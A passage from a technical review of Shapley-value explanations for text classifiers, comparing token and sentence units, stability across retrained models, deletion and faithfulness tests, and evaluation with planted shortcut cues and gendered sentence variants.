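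Summing token scores to get sentence scores removed this advantage, and the top sentences were less stable than the top tokens in eight of the twelve combinations. Errors accumulate in a sum. If 25 token scores have independent errors of 0.02 each, their sum has an error of 0.10. Scoring sentences directly is therefore more stable because the calculation has fewer players, and grouping token scores by sentence does not improve stability.

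### Retrained and untrained models

Zafar and colleagues also applied two tests from earlier work. In one, they retrained each model from different random starting weights and compared the explanations. The two versions predicted the same class for at least 96% of the test texts on IMDB and Wiki and for 80% to 91% on Medical, so an analyst might hope their explanations would be similar too.

On IMDB and Medical, the two versions agreed more closely on sentences than on tokens for every model. With BERT on IMDB, their sets of top sentences were identical in 53% of reviews, but their sets of top tokens never were. Matching two or three sentences is much easier than matching dozens of tokens, but chance cannot account for the result, since two random choices of two sentences out of eight are the same only 1 time in 28.

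On Wiki, the token lists agreed better for all four models, by 4 to 25 points. This may be because a promotional tone is spread over many sentences with similar scores, so small differences between models reorder them. Sentence scores that hardly change between runs can still change when a developer retrains the classifier.

The other test compared the trained model with a copy whose classification layers had random weights. Low overlap is better here because an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. Sentences had the lower overlap in ten of the twelve combinations.

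This result is weaker than it looks, because the overlap measure behaves differently for short lists. If two explanations rank eight sentences at random, their top two have nothing in common in 15 of 28 cases, so the median overlap is 0%. For random rankings of a few hundred tokens, the median is about 14%. A difference of -14 points could therefore appear even if both kinds of explanation matched their counterparts only by chance. Most of the differences on IMDB and Medical are no larger than that, but chance does not explain the -44 on Wiki.

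### The annotation experiment

To test whether the highlights help people, Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 film reviews or 50 Wikipedia extracts each. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words and a third saw highlighted sentences. The researchers chose which words and sentences to highlight by their scores for a BERT classifier. Workers had to find the correct label, not predict the classifier's answer.

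| Highlights | IMDB: correct answers | IMDB: minutes for 50 texts | Wiki: correct answers | Wiki: minutes for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35 | 62% | 38 |
| Words | 80% | 35 | 61% | 52 |
| Sentences | 84% | 35 | 65% | 34 |

On IMDB, people did best without highlights. Accuracy differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.001), but the difference between word and sentence highlights (p = 0.03) did not meet the threshold of 0.017 that Zafar and colleagues had set to allow for several comparisons. On Wiki, accuracy did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.19) or between word and sentence highlights (p = 0.10), although Zafar and colleagues describe the improvement from sentence highlights as significant.

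The 4,100 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each person gave 50 of them and each group had only 12 to 15 people. The statistical tests treated all answers as independent, but one or two unusually careful or careless workers could have shifted a group's result. They could also have shifted the long average time for highlighted words on Wiki, since times varied widely within each group.

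Both kinds of highlight covered at most 10% of the text, so the program cut off any sentence that went over the limit. For an average film review, 10% is 23 words, or about one sentence. The experiment therefore tested a very short extract rather than a full set of sentence scores.

Zafar and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring units one after another until the classifier changed its answer. With BERT on IMDB, this took 15% of the text when deleting tokens and 61% when deleting sentences. Deleting a sentence also removes its neutral words, which gives tokens an advantage on this measure. Zafar and colleagues suggest that evidence scattered over many sentences also contributed to the gap. Comparing the two kinds of sentence score is fairer, and direct scores did better than sums for every task and model. On IMDB, BERT changed its answer after 61% of the text was deleted using direct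 scores and 68% using summed scores.

### SyntaxShap's coalitions

Grammar can also guide the calculation without changing the players. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SYNTAXSHAP*, present a method that scores single tokens but uses only coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree. This tree links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, usually with the main verb at the top. For a word at level $l$ of the tree, the method considers three kinds of coalition:

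- the empty coalition
- for each higher level, all the words above that level plus any selection of words from it
- all the words above level $l$ plus any selection of the other words at level $l$

A word's score is the unweighted average change in the output when the word joins each of these coalitions. In "The dog chased cats", "chased" is at the top, "dog" and "cats" are below it, and "the" is below "dog". The method adds "dog" only to the empty coalition, to "chased" and to "chased cats", whereas an ordinary Shapley value uses all eight coalitions of the other three words.

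In the "not good" example, with "good" at the top of the tree and "not" below it, "good" can join only the empty coalition, so its score is its separate effect, 0.8. "Not" can join the empty coalition or "good", so its score is the average of -0.2 and -1.5, or -0.85. The scores sum to -0.05, although the phrase's output is -0.7. "Not" gets all the credit for the reversal, as many readers would expect, but half of the interaction is missing from the total.

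The scores don't add up because the method leaves out most of the orders in which words can join a coalition and weights the remaining coalitions equally. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't add up, but attribute this to outputs that can fall when words join. Ordinary Shapley values add up even for such outputs.

The method was tested on explaining a language model's next-token predictions for sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. For each explanation, the test kept the highest-scoring half of the words and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fell. Smaller drops are better, and the ranges cover three collections of sentences.

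| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxShap | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| SHAP's token tree | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Random scores | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

SyntaxShap beat SHAP's token tree on both GPT-2 and Mistral, but permutation sampling and leave-one-out did better than SyntaxShap on GPT-2. On Mistral, those two methods did worse than random scores, so it is hard to tell how meaningful SyntaxShap's lead is there. SyntaxShap also depends on the parser that produces the syntax tree. Amara and colleagues recommend it only for single English sentences with simple grammar.

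### Units that the analyst defines

Captum, the software library Zafar and colleagues used to compute their scores, lets analysts choose the players. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", followed by the start of a sentence about Dave's interests. The players are the name, the city, the state, the occupation and the pronoun. The other words always stay in the text. Each player has its own replacement, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "doctor" for "lawyer".

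These replacements keep the sentence grammatical, but each score is now relative to a particular alternative. For example, "lawyer" might score differently against "doctor" than against "plumber". Treating a city and its state as separate players can also produce odd combinations such as "Palm Coast, WA". The library can therefore group the two into one player, or draw replacements at random from a list.

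A player can also be a whole example in the prompt. Miglani and colleagues gave a language model four labelled sample reviews before asking it to classify a new, favourable review. All four samples had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive", and the lowest, -0.28, belonged to a favourable sample with the correct label. Token scores would show each sample's effect less directly. The paper demonstrates the tool through such examples and does not measure whether larger units give better explanations than tokens.

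*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* presents FeatureSHAP, which automatically divides programming prompts or code into segments. GPT-4.1 mini splits prompts into requirements and descriptions, and a parser splits code into statements. FeatureSHAP then removes segments and measures how similar the new output of the model being explained is to the original.

In the code-writing task, FeatureSHAP ran the model on about 7 coalitions per prompt, while TokenSHAP, which scores single tokens in a similar way, needed about 142 shortened prompts. With GPT-4.1 nano, FeatureSHAP took an average of 15 seconds and cost 0.2 cents, compared with 51 seconds and 1.5 cents for TokenSHAP. However, seven segments have 128 possible coalitions, so a sample of seven contains little information about how the segments interact.

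To test accuracy, the researchers inserted an irrelevant segment into each prompt and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. The inserted segment should then score close to zero. In the code-writing task, inserted nonsensical sentences scored an average of 0.01 to 0.03 with FeatureSHAP and 0.04 to 0.10 with summed TokenSHAP scores, depending on the model.

The researchers selected these cases in a way that favours FeatureSHAP. Removing the inserted segment from the full prompt has no effect by construction, so leave-one-out on segments would score a perfect zero. The selection doesn't guarantee this for TokenSHAP, which removes one word of the nonsense at a time. A segment can also have a Shapley value above zero even when removing it has no effect, as with either word in "awful, broken". The test shows that FeatureSHAP rarely gives credit to text the model doesn't need, but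 not that it divides the remaining credit correctly.

The 37 people in the paper's survey typically rated the explanations 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. They saw only the segment version, so their ratings are not evidence that people prefer it to token scores.

### Stability against detail

Scoring sentences directly is a good way to find which part of a long text matters. It involves few players, often few enough to calculate the scores exactly. Deleting whole sentences also leaves the remaining text grammatical, although a pronoun may lose the name it refers to. Zafar and colleagues used unknown tokens instead of deletion, so their models still received unnatural inputs.

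Scoring a whole sentence can hide opposite effects within it, because they cancel. If "superb" adds 0.8 in "The acting is superb but the plot is terrible" and "terrible" subtracts 0.8, the sentence scores 0, the same as a sentence the classifier ignores. Small details can also be lost. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that sentence-level attribution is inadequate when users want to trace a particular number, year or name in a language model's answer.

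An analyst can score the sentences first, then use Owen values to divide an important sentence's score among its words. The word scores add up to the direct sentence score. Sampling error returns at the word level, but only for the sentences the analyst chooses to examine.

Using larger units also lets the analyst choose how to group the words, and that choice can affect the conclusion. Suppose a classifier rejects a job application only if "she", "nurse" and "part-time" are all present. With words as players, "she" gets 1/3 of the credit. If the analyst groups "nurse" and "part-time" into one player, "she" gets 1/2. If the whole sentence "She worked as a part-time nurse" is one player, "she" has no score of its own.

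A similar problem affects inputs other than text. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that common ways of preparing data can greatly alter SHAP explanations, and that someone could use these methods to hide the importance of a protected characteristic with little effect on the predictions. Analysts can guard against this in text by choosing how to divide it into units before they see any scores, then repeating the calculation with a second reasonable division.

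Automatic splitting removes some of this freedom, but the division it produces can vary between runs, so even exact scores can differ from one run to the next. In the FeatureSHAP study, each prompt was split ten times, and the most common division appeared in 86% of the runs on average. For at least half of the prompts it appeared in all ten runs, but in the worst case it appeared in only two of the ten.

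### Averages over a corpus

Developers often want to know how a classifier uses a word in general. The usual approach is to average the word's score over a corpus, meaning a large collection of texts. Suppose "good" scores 0.80 in 80% of the texts that contain it and 0.15, its score in "not good", in the rest. Its mean is

$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.67$$

"Good" does not score near the mean of 0.67 in any text. The mean correctly predicts the word's total credit over many similar texts, but it does not describe either of the word's two uses.

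Other summaries show different parts of the pattern. In the next table, each of four words occurs in ten hypothetical texts.

| Word | Scores in ten texts | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Positive scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.80 in eight, 0.15 in two | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 of 10 | 0.26 |
| "plot" | 0.02 in all ten | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| "cheap" | 0.60 in five, -0.60 in five | 0 | 0.60 | 5 of 10 | 0.60 |
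| "fine" | 0.10 in nine, -0.90 in one | 0 | 0.18 | 9 of 10 | 0.30 |

The signed mean makes "cheap" and "fine" look irrelevant. The mean absolute score shows that they matter, but not in which direction. Counting signs treats "good" and "plot" alike, although "good" has a large effect and "plot" has almost none. The standard deviation shows that "good" has more than one use, but an analyst has to look at the individual scores to find out what they are.

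Sampling error also affects each summary differently. Suppose a word's true score is always 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.05. Over 100 texts, the signed mean has a standard error of 0.005. The mean absolute score stays at about 0.04 however many texts the analyst adds, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from canceling. Sampling error inflates the standard deviation of the scores across texts, so part of the apparent difference between contexts may be noise.

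### Averages and counts in practice

Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, studied two BERT classifiers that labelled what students said while solving problems together, one by type of activity and the other by emotional state. For each class, they averaged each word's signed SHAP scores over the test utterances and listed the 20 words whose means were furthest from zero.

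Many of the results made sense. "Radius" (0.60) and "diagram" (0.52) counted towards "building shared understanding", and "huh" (0.78) towards a negative emotional state. But ranking words by the size of their signed mean puts words like "cheap" at the bottom of the list, because their positive and negative scores cancel. The study doesn't report how many utterances contained each word or how much the scores varied, so a mean of 0.60 could be based on one utterance or many.

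This matters because the activity lists drew on about 800 different words from only 912 test utterances, so many of the words were probably rare, and rare words tend to dominate such lists. Suppose 400 words occur once each, their true means are all 0, and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest score will typically be around 0.6 in size by chance alone. If a word with the same true mean occurs 25 times, its average score has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it will rarely exceed 0.12 in size.

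The study's most useful finding came from going back to the texts. "Alcohol" had a positive mean for several problem-solving classes, and the transcripts showed that students had talked about drinking and driving while calculating the width of a road. Wong and colleagues suggest that BERT had associated the word with driving during pre-training. They cite a modest similarity of 0.272 between "alcoholic" and "driving" in a separate language tool, but this is weak evidence about BERT. The classifier may instead have learned the link from similar conversations in its own training data.

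*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) counts the signs of SHAP scores instead. The tool looks for groups of texts in which a classifier makes many errors, such as all the texts that contain a certain word. For each class, it counts the texts in the group where a token has a positive SHAP score and those where it has a negative one. To keep the display fast, it includes only the three tokens with the largest absolute scores in each text.

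This limit can distort the counts. If "good" occurs in 100 reviews but is among the top three tokens in only 30, the chart might show 28 positive scores and 2 negative ones, omitting the other 70 reviews. A word must also outrank more tokens to reach the top three in a long text than in a short one.

Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a sentiment classifier for tweets. They found from the counts that "isis" regularly pushed the classifier towards "negative", although several of the tweets were neutral news reports. The word was rare in the training data, which came from earlier years than the test data. The consistent sign was a clue here that the classifier was treating the name as negative regardless of what the tweet said about it.

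### Word frequency and context

A word's mean score over the texts that contain it measures its typical effect when present. Its mean over the whole corpus, with a score of 0 wherever it is absent, measures how much it contributes overall. Suppose "good" appears in 300 of 1,000 reviews with a mean score of 0.67, and "atrocious" appears in two with a mean score of -0.90. "Atrocious" has the stronger effect when present, but its mean over all 1,000 reviews is -0.002, compared with 0.20 for "good". Finding words that could cause a surprising error requires the mean over texts containing the word, and describing the classifier's everyday behaviour requires the mean over the whole corpus.

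The number of texts should appear beside the mean. For "good", with a standard deviation of 0.26, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 requires about 104 independent texts. Ten uses of "good" in one review, or ten remarks from one conversation about alcohol, provide less information than ten separate texts.

Averaging over more texts makes the mean of 0.67 more precise, but the mean still doesn't describe either use of "good". To describe each use, the analyst has to group the texts by context, for example by whether "not" occurs shortly before the word. The group means are then 0.80 and 0.15, and the standard deviation within each group is 0. In real texts, scores will still vary within a group, and if the standard deviation is large, the analyst has reason to read the group's highest- and lowest-scoring examples before reporting an average.

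## Checking scores against retrained models, deletions and planted cues

Averaging over many texts makes a score more precise, but the score may still describe the classifier wrongly. An analyst can compare estimated scores with exact ones for a short text, but the exact scores for a long text are unknown. Researchers therefore retrain the model, delete tokens from the text, or plant an artificial cue in the training data, and check whether the explanation responds as it should.

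### A retrained model and an untrained one

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) applied two of these checks to token scores in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four tasks. Three were to classify the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDB). The fourth was to predict a person's profession from a short biography.

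As in *More Than Words*, each classifier was trained twice, with different random starting weights in its classification layers. An untrained version had random weights in those layers and the same network below them. The two trained versions gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the test texts, and the comparison covered only those texts. The trained versions should have similar explanations, while those of the untrained version should differ.

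They compared KernelSHAP with three gradient methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. As in the sentence experiments, they measured the overlap between the top quarters of two rankings. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of task and model.

| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained and an untrained model | Combinations where the two figures were within 10 points |
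|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |

If each list has 25 tokens, an overlap of 65% means the lists share about 20 of them, and 29% means about 11. Two random lists would share about six. KernelSHAP separated trained from untrained models much better than the gradient methods did. The plain gradient gave nearly the same list of tokens whether or not the classification layers had been trained, probably because its scores mainly reflect the layers below them.

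KernelSHAP failed in one of the 16 combinations, RoBERTa on IMDB, where the overlap was 85% with the untrained model and only 50% with the retrained one. The untrained model's predicted label didn't change until almost every token was removed, so the model seems to have predicted the same label for nearly any text. Without this case, KernelSHAP's average overlap with untrained models falls to 25%.

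The 65% is harder to interpret because KernelSHAP had the same sampling budget as in the sentence experiments, and with that budget two runs on the same model can disagree about a long review. Zafar and colleagues did not report the overlap between repeated runs on one model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 35 points comes from sampling error rather than differences between the models.

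Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran the missing control on a table of 30 medical measurements. They trained 20 small neural networks and counted the pairs of measurements that changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. This happened to 87% of pairs between networks, but to 11% when they kept one network and changed only the random background data that KernelSHAP uses as replacements. Differences between models were the main cause of the reordering here, but a review with hundreds of tokens has far more sampling error than this table.

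### Equal predictions from different models

Zafar and colleagues count the differences between retrained models' explanations as a failure of the explanation methods. They cite implementation invariance, the principle that functionally equivalent models must have identical explanations. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* that functionally equivalent models make the same prediction for every possible input, whereas retrained models usually just have similar accuracy. They also cite the objection that two different procedures can reach the same answer, in which case accurate explanations of them would differ.

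Exact Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs $v(S)$, so two models that return the same output for every coalition have the same exact scores, however they work inside. If the exact scores differ, the outputs must differ for at least one coalition. This can happen even when both models give the full text the same label, because the full text is only one of $2^n$ coalitions.

Suppose one complaint classifier returns 1 if a text contains "awful" and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for "broken". Both return 1 for "awful, broken". The exact scores for "awful" and "broken" are 1 and 0 in the first classifier, and 0 and 1 in the second. The two explanations therefore have different top words, but both are correct. Zafar and colleagues name this kind of redundant evidence as one possible cause of their results.

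When two models' estimated scores differ, an analyst can run both models on the same sample of coalitions to check whether the difference comes from the models or from the estimates. The earlier bound for two replacements also holds for two models. If their outputs differ by at most $D$ on every coalition, their exact scores differ by at most $2D$. A much larger gap between the estimated scores then suggests sampling error.

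Bogaert and colleagues recommend showing how explanations are distributed over many equally accurate models. If every possible explanation were equally likely, choosing one would be arbitrary. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to separate news reports from opinion pieces, and drew box plots of each word's scores across training runs. They also trained a logistic regression on linguistic features of the articles. It was less accurate, but training always reached the same solution and so gave the same explanations.

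The distribution of scores across retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. But someone whose post has been blocked needs an explanation of the classifier that blocked it, even if a retrained version would have relied on other words.

### Two hundred fine-tuned models

Loncour and colleagues studied this variation with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset. They computed scores with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than SHAP. This method always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so all the variation came from training. The random seed controlled the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the classification layers and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

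The stability test used only models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and texts that all those models labelled the same way. Stability was the average correlation between each model's explanation and the mean explanation of the other models. A value of 1 means that all the models give the words the same relative scores, and random scores would give about 0.

The first dataset had 10,000 sentences of ten words each. Every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. The second dataset had the same sentences with the words shuffled. The comparison covered 100 models per dataset, all with perfect test accuracy. Explanations were almost perfectly stable for the normal sentences and slightly less so for the shuffled ones. The difference was statistically significant for 79 of the 80 texts compared.

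In another dataset, a random word replaced "James", so the second class had no marker except the absence of "John". Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. The correlation may exaggerate the disagreement, because it ignores the size of the scores. When no word is decisive, all the scores can be close to zero, and tiny differences between them determine the correlation. Reporting the size of the scores as well would show whether the disagreement matters.

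Stability also differed between two realistic tasks, with explanations more stable for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or number theory than for classifying French texts as news or opinion. The abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but they were also shorter (148 tokens on average against 339), in a different language and easier to classify (99.8% accuracy against about 96%). The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, and Shapley values might vary by a different amount.

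### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair in order, without ties.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking has to rank one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for the second model. But that model scores $k$ higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

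The argument is sound, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A fixed ranking obviously cannot match two models that disagree, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge when they compare their result with Arrow's theorem on voting. The theorem shows that the same ranking cannot be expected to hold for all retrained versions of a classifier, but it does not rule out a faithful and complete explanation of one particular version.

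How often the assumption holds must be tested experimentally. A survey of 77 public datasets, focused mainly on tree-based models, found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Correlation alone was not enough to make rankings unstable. In a set of real loan applications, three groups of correlated features kept the same order in every comparison because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

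The proposed remedy is to average the scores over $M$ models and report a tie where no clear order remains. If two features' average scores differ by $\Delta$ and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, the recommended number of models is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the formula carries over to tokens, ranking two tokens whose scores differ by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would require averaging scores from 17 fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging can also be slow to stabilize a ranking. For the least stable pair in the medical data, the order changed in 45% of comparisons between single models and still in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The average also doesn't describe any classifier that people use.

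Caraker and colleagues describe their results for transformers as preliminary. They scored each token by the average attention it received, which is not a Shapley value. When they added random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights, 88% of neighbouring token pairs changed order in more than 10% of cases. When they instead fine-tuned the model with five different seeds, only 14.5% of pairs did. With five models, one model that ranks a pair differently changes that pair's rate by at least 20 percentage points, so the 40% they report for "not" and "bad" is a rough figure. The assumption about correlated groups also concerns columns of a table, not positions in a sentence. The theorem's logic applies to any two tokens that retrained models rank in opposite orders, but these results don't establish how common such pairs are under SHAP.

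### Deletion tests

A deletion test keeps the model fixed and removes tokens from the text, starting with the highest-scoring one. The output should change sooner than it does under random removal. Zafar and colleagues measured the share of tokens they had to remove before the label changed. Averaged over their 16 trained classifiers, that share was 27% for KernelSHAP and 62% for random order. KernelSHAP did better than every gradient method on all 16 classifiers.

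The test was biased towards KernelSHAP because the test and KernelSHAP both replaced missing tokens with the unknown token. KernelSHAP had therefore already measured how the classifier responds to the kind of damaged text that the test creates. Such text is often out-of-distribution, so an early change of label may partly reflect the damage.

A deletion test can also penalise exact Shapley values. Suppose a classifier labels a text as a complaint if its output is above 0.5. It adds 0.44 if "awful" or "broken" is present, and 0.20 if "late" is present. For "awful, broken, late", the output is 0.64 and the Shapley values are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.20. Deleting the words in that order changes the label only after two deletions, because "broken" still adds 0.44 when "awful" is gone. Deleting "late" first changes the label immediately. The Shapley values are correct, but the test favours scores that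 rank words so that the fewest deletions change the label.

Insertion tests run in the other direction and restore tokens to a masked text. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts, defines the two tests as

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mask}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ins}} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{masked start}}$$

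$P$ is the predicted probability of dementia. If the selected tokens support the prediction, both numbers should be positive. The insertion test starts from a text in which the selected tokens are masked. If no other tokens are masked, restoring them recreates the original text, so the two numbers are always equal. Insertion adds information only if other tokens are masked too, as in a fully masked text. It then measures whether the selected tokens are enough for the prediction, while deletion measures whether they are necessary.

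### Deletion on an untrained model

Zafar and colleagues also ran the deletion test on their untrained models, and KernelSHAP again beat random order. They list this as a failed check, but an untrained classifier's random weights still make it respond to some tokens more than others, and a correct explanation should identify those tokens.

Suppose a classifier with random weights gives "dull" 0.7 and "film" -0.1, and chooses class A when the sum is above zero. The exact Shapley values of "dull film" are also 0.7 and -0.1. Deleting "dull" first changes the label after one word, or 50% of the text. Deleting in random order takes one word half the time and two words otherwise, an average of 75% of the text. Deleting the highest-scoring word first changes the label sooner on average because the scores describe the classifier correctly, even though it has not been trained to detect sentiment.

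The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible. The raw percentages are also hard to compare between models. For BERT on SST-2, random order required deleting 61% of the tokens with the trained model and 49% with the untrained one, while KernelSHAP required 22% and 26%. An analyst should therefore compare each explanation with random order on the same model. Zafar and colleagues also recommend measuring an untrained model as a baseline before relying on a deletion test.

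### Faithfulness measures from 2026

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the output depends on, but testing it requires a more exact definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the paper on Steerling-8B, defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of input changes, such as masking one token, within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that the model was trained on inputs with such changes.

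Exact Shapley values can fail the prediction requirement, because deleting "good" from "not good" raises the output even though "good" has a positive score. A BERT classifier fine-tuned only on complete texts can fail the training requirement when the test masks most tokens. Under this definition, the same scores may be faithful for one kind of edit but not another, so anyone claiming faithfulness should specify the kind of edit.

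A different problem arises when tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. In a soft deletion test, the program turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1 and keeps each token with that probability. It then measures how far the output has moved. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that such tests can reward a method merely for having high scores. One of the measures they examined, Soft-NS, checks whether the kept tokens are enough to preserve the output:

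$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

$D_0$ is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the original text and for an empty text. $D$ is the same distance with the kept tokens in place of the empty text. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them half those scores. Both methods give the tokens the same relative importance, but the first keeps two tokens on average and the second keeps one, so the first will usually look better.

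Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. To keep one token on average, the first method's scores are raised to a power of about 2.43, which turns them into 0.58, 0.29, 0.11 and 0.02. They repeat the test for different numbers of kept tokens. On Llama and Mistral models, no explanation method consistently scored best on the corrected Soft-NS.

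They also propose running each test in two ways. The model can recompute its attention for the damaged text or reuse the attention weights from the original. Reusing the weights separates the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of changes in the other tokens' attention. Because Shapley values can be negative, the analyst has to convert them to numbers between 0 and 1 before any soft test, and the choice of conversion may change the result.

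### Planted cues

Deletion tests can't check an explanation against a known correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which tokens the classifier uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) create a known answer by changing the training data. They add artificial tokens to the vocabulary, then enlarge the training data by 20% with texts whose labels depend only on those tokens. An explanation of the resulting classifier should then rank the planted tokens highest.

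They used three kinds of cue:

- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if a second special token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label

Before testing any explanation, the researchers checked that the classifiers had learned the cues. BERT models trained with cues were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a cue. Models trained on the original data were right only 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Training with cues lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

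The main measure was precision, the share of the cue's tokens that an explanation ranked at the top. If a cue has two tokens and an explanation ranks only one of them in its top two, the explanation scores 0.5. The ranges below are for BERT on SST-2, IMDB and a dataset of toxic comments.

| Method | Single token | Two tokens together | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
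| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.50 |

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested was LIME, which also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered texts. With enough samples, LIME found nearly every single-token cue but often missed part of a two-token cue. A method that finds single-token cues may therefore still fail when tokens interact.

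The length of the gradient did best, but in experiments by Zafar and colleagues, a score of the same type barely distinguished trained from untrained models. A method can evidently find a very strong cue and still respond too little to what the classification layers have learned.

### When the answer key is wrong for Shapley values

A planted cue is a fair test of Shapley values only if the rest of the text does not support the same label. Suppose a text contains one ordinary word and two planted tokens that together signal "negative". The classifier gives "negative" a score of 1 when both planted tokens are present. Otherwise, it predicts the label that the ordinary word supports, or gives a score of 0.5 if that word is missing.

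| Exact Shapley value for "negative" | Other word is "superb" | Other word is "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Each planted token | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| The other word | -0.33 | 0.33 |

With "superb", the planted tokens rank highest, as the test requires. With "awful", the ordinary word ranks highest, because it determines the label by itself and the planted tokens are often added after it, when the label is already fixed. In that case, the test would give exact scores a precision of no more than 0.5.

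Bastings and colleagues also ran their tests with cues that contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so this problem cannot explain most of the failures they found. Anyone testing SHAP should still use contradicting cues, because redundant evidence lowers Shapley values by design.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) applied SHAP to planted cues in a BERT model that sorts Yelp reviews into five ratings, and varied how reliably the cue predicted the rating. Over 100 reviews, the average SHAP value of a single-term cue for the highest rating was 1.58 at full strength and 0.53 at a strength setting of 0.8. The scores fell as the cue became less useful, as they should. However, the average does not show how often the cue was the top-ranked token, and the scores could fall as expected without being accurate.

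*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) extends this approach. It looks for the attention heads that respond to a planted cue, builds token scores from them, and compares those scores with Integrated Gradients and LIME. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it lacks SHAP's main convenience of needing only the model's outputs.

### Cues in natural sentences

Artificial tokens are easy to verify but unlike ordinary language. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) instead rewrote 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries in female, male and non-binary versions. "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" becomes male when "he" and "his" replace the pronouns. A BERT model has to identify the version. The versions are otherwise identical, so only the changed words carry information about the label, and an explanation should credit those words.

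If an explanation highlights "cat", either the explanation method is wrong or the classifier really responds to "cat" because of associations it picked up in pre-training. Wilming and colleagues want to detect such associations, so they judge explanations against the data rather than the model. They found that explanations matched the changed words better when fine-tuning or retraining included BERT's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. A poor match is therefore a reason to examine the classifier as well as the explanation. Deleting "cat" and checking whether the output changes would help show whether the classifier responds to it.

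Wilming and colleagues also criticise deletion-based measures, because a model can cancel out noise in one word by using another that has no statistical link to the label. The second word, called a suppressor, is important under a deletion test but not under a test based on the data. Shapley values describe the model, so they should give a suppressor credit if it changes the output.

### Detectors of machine-written text

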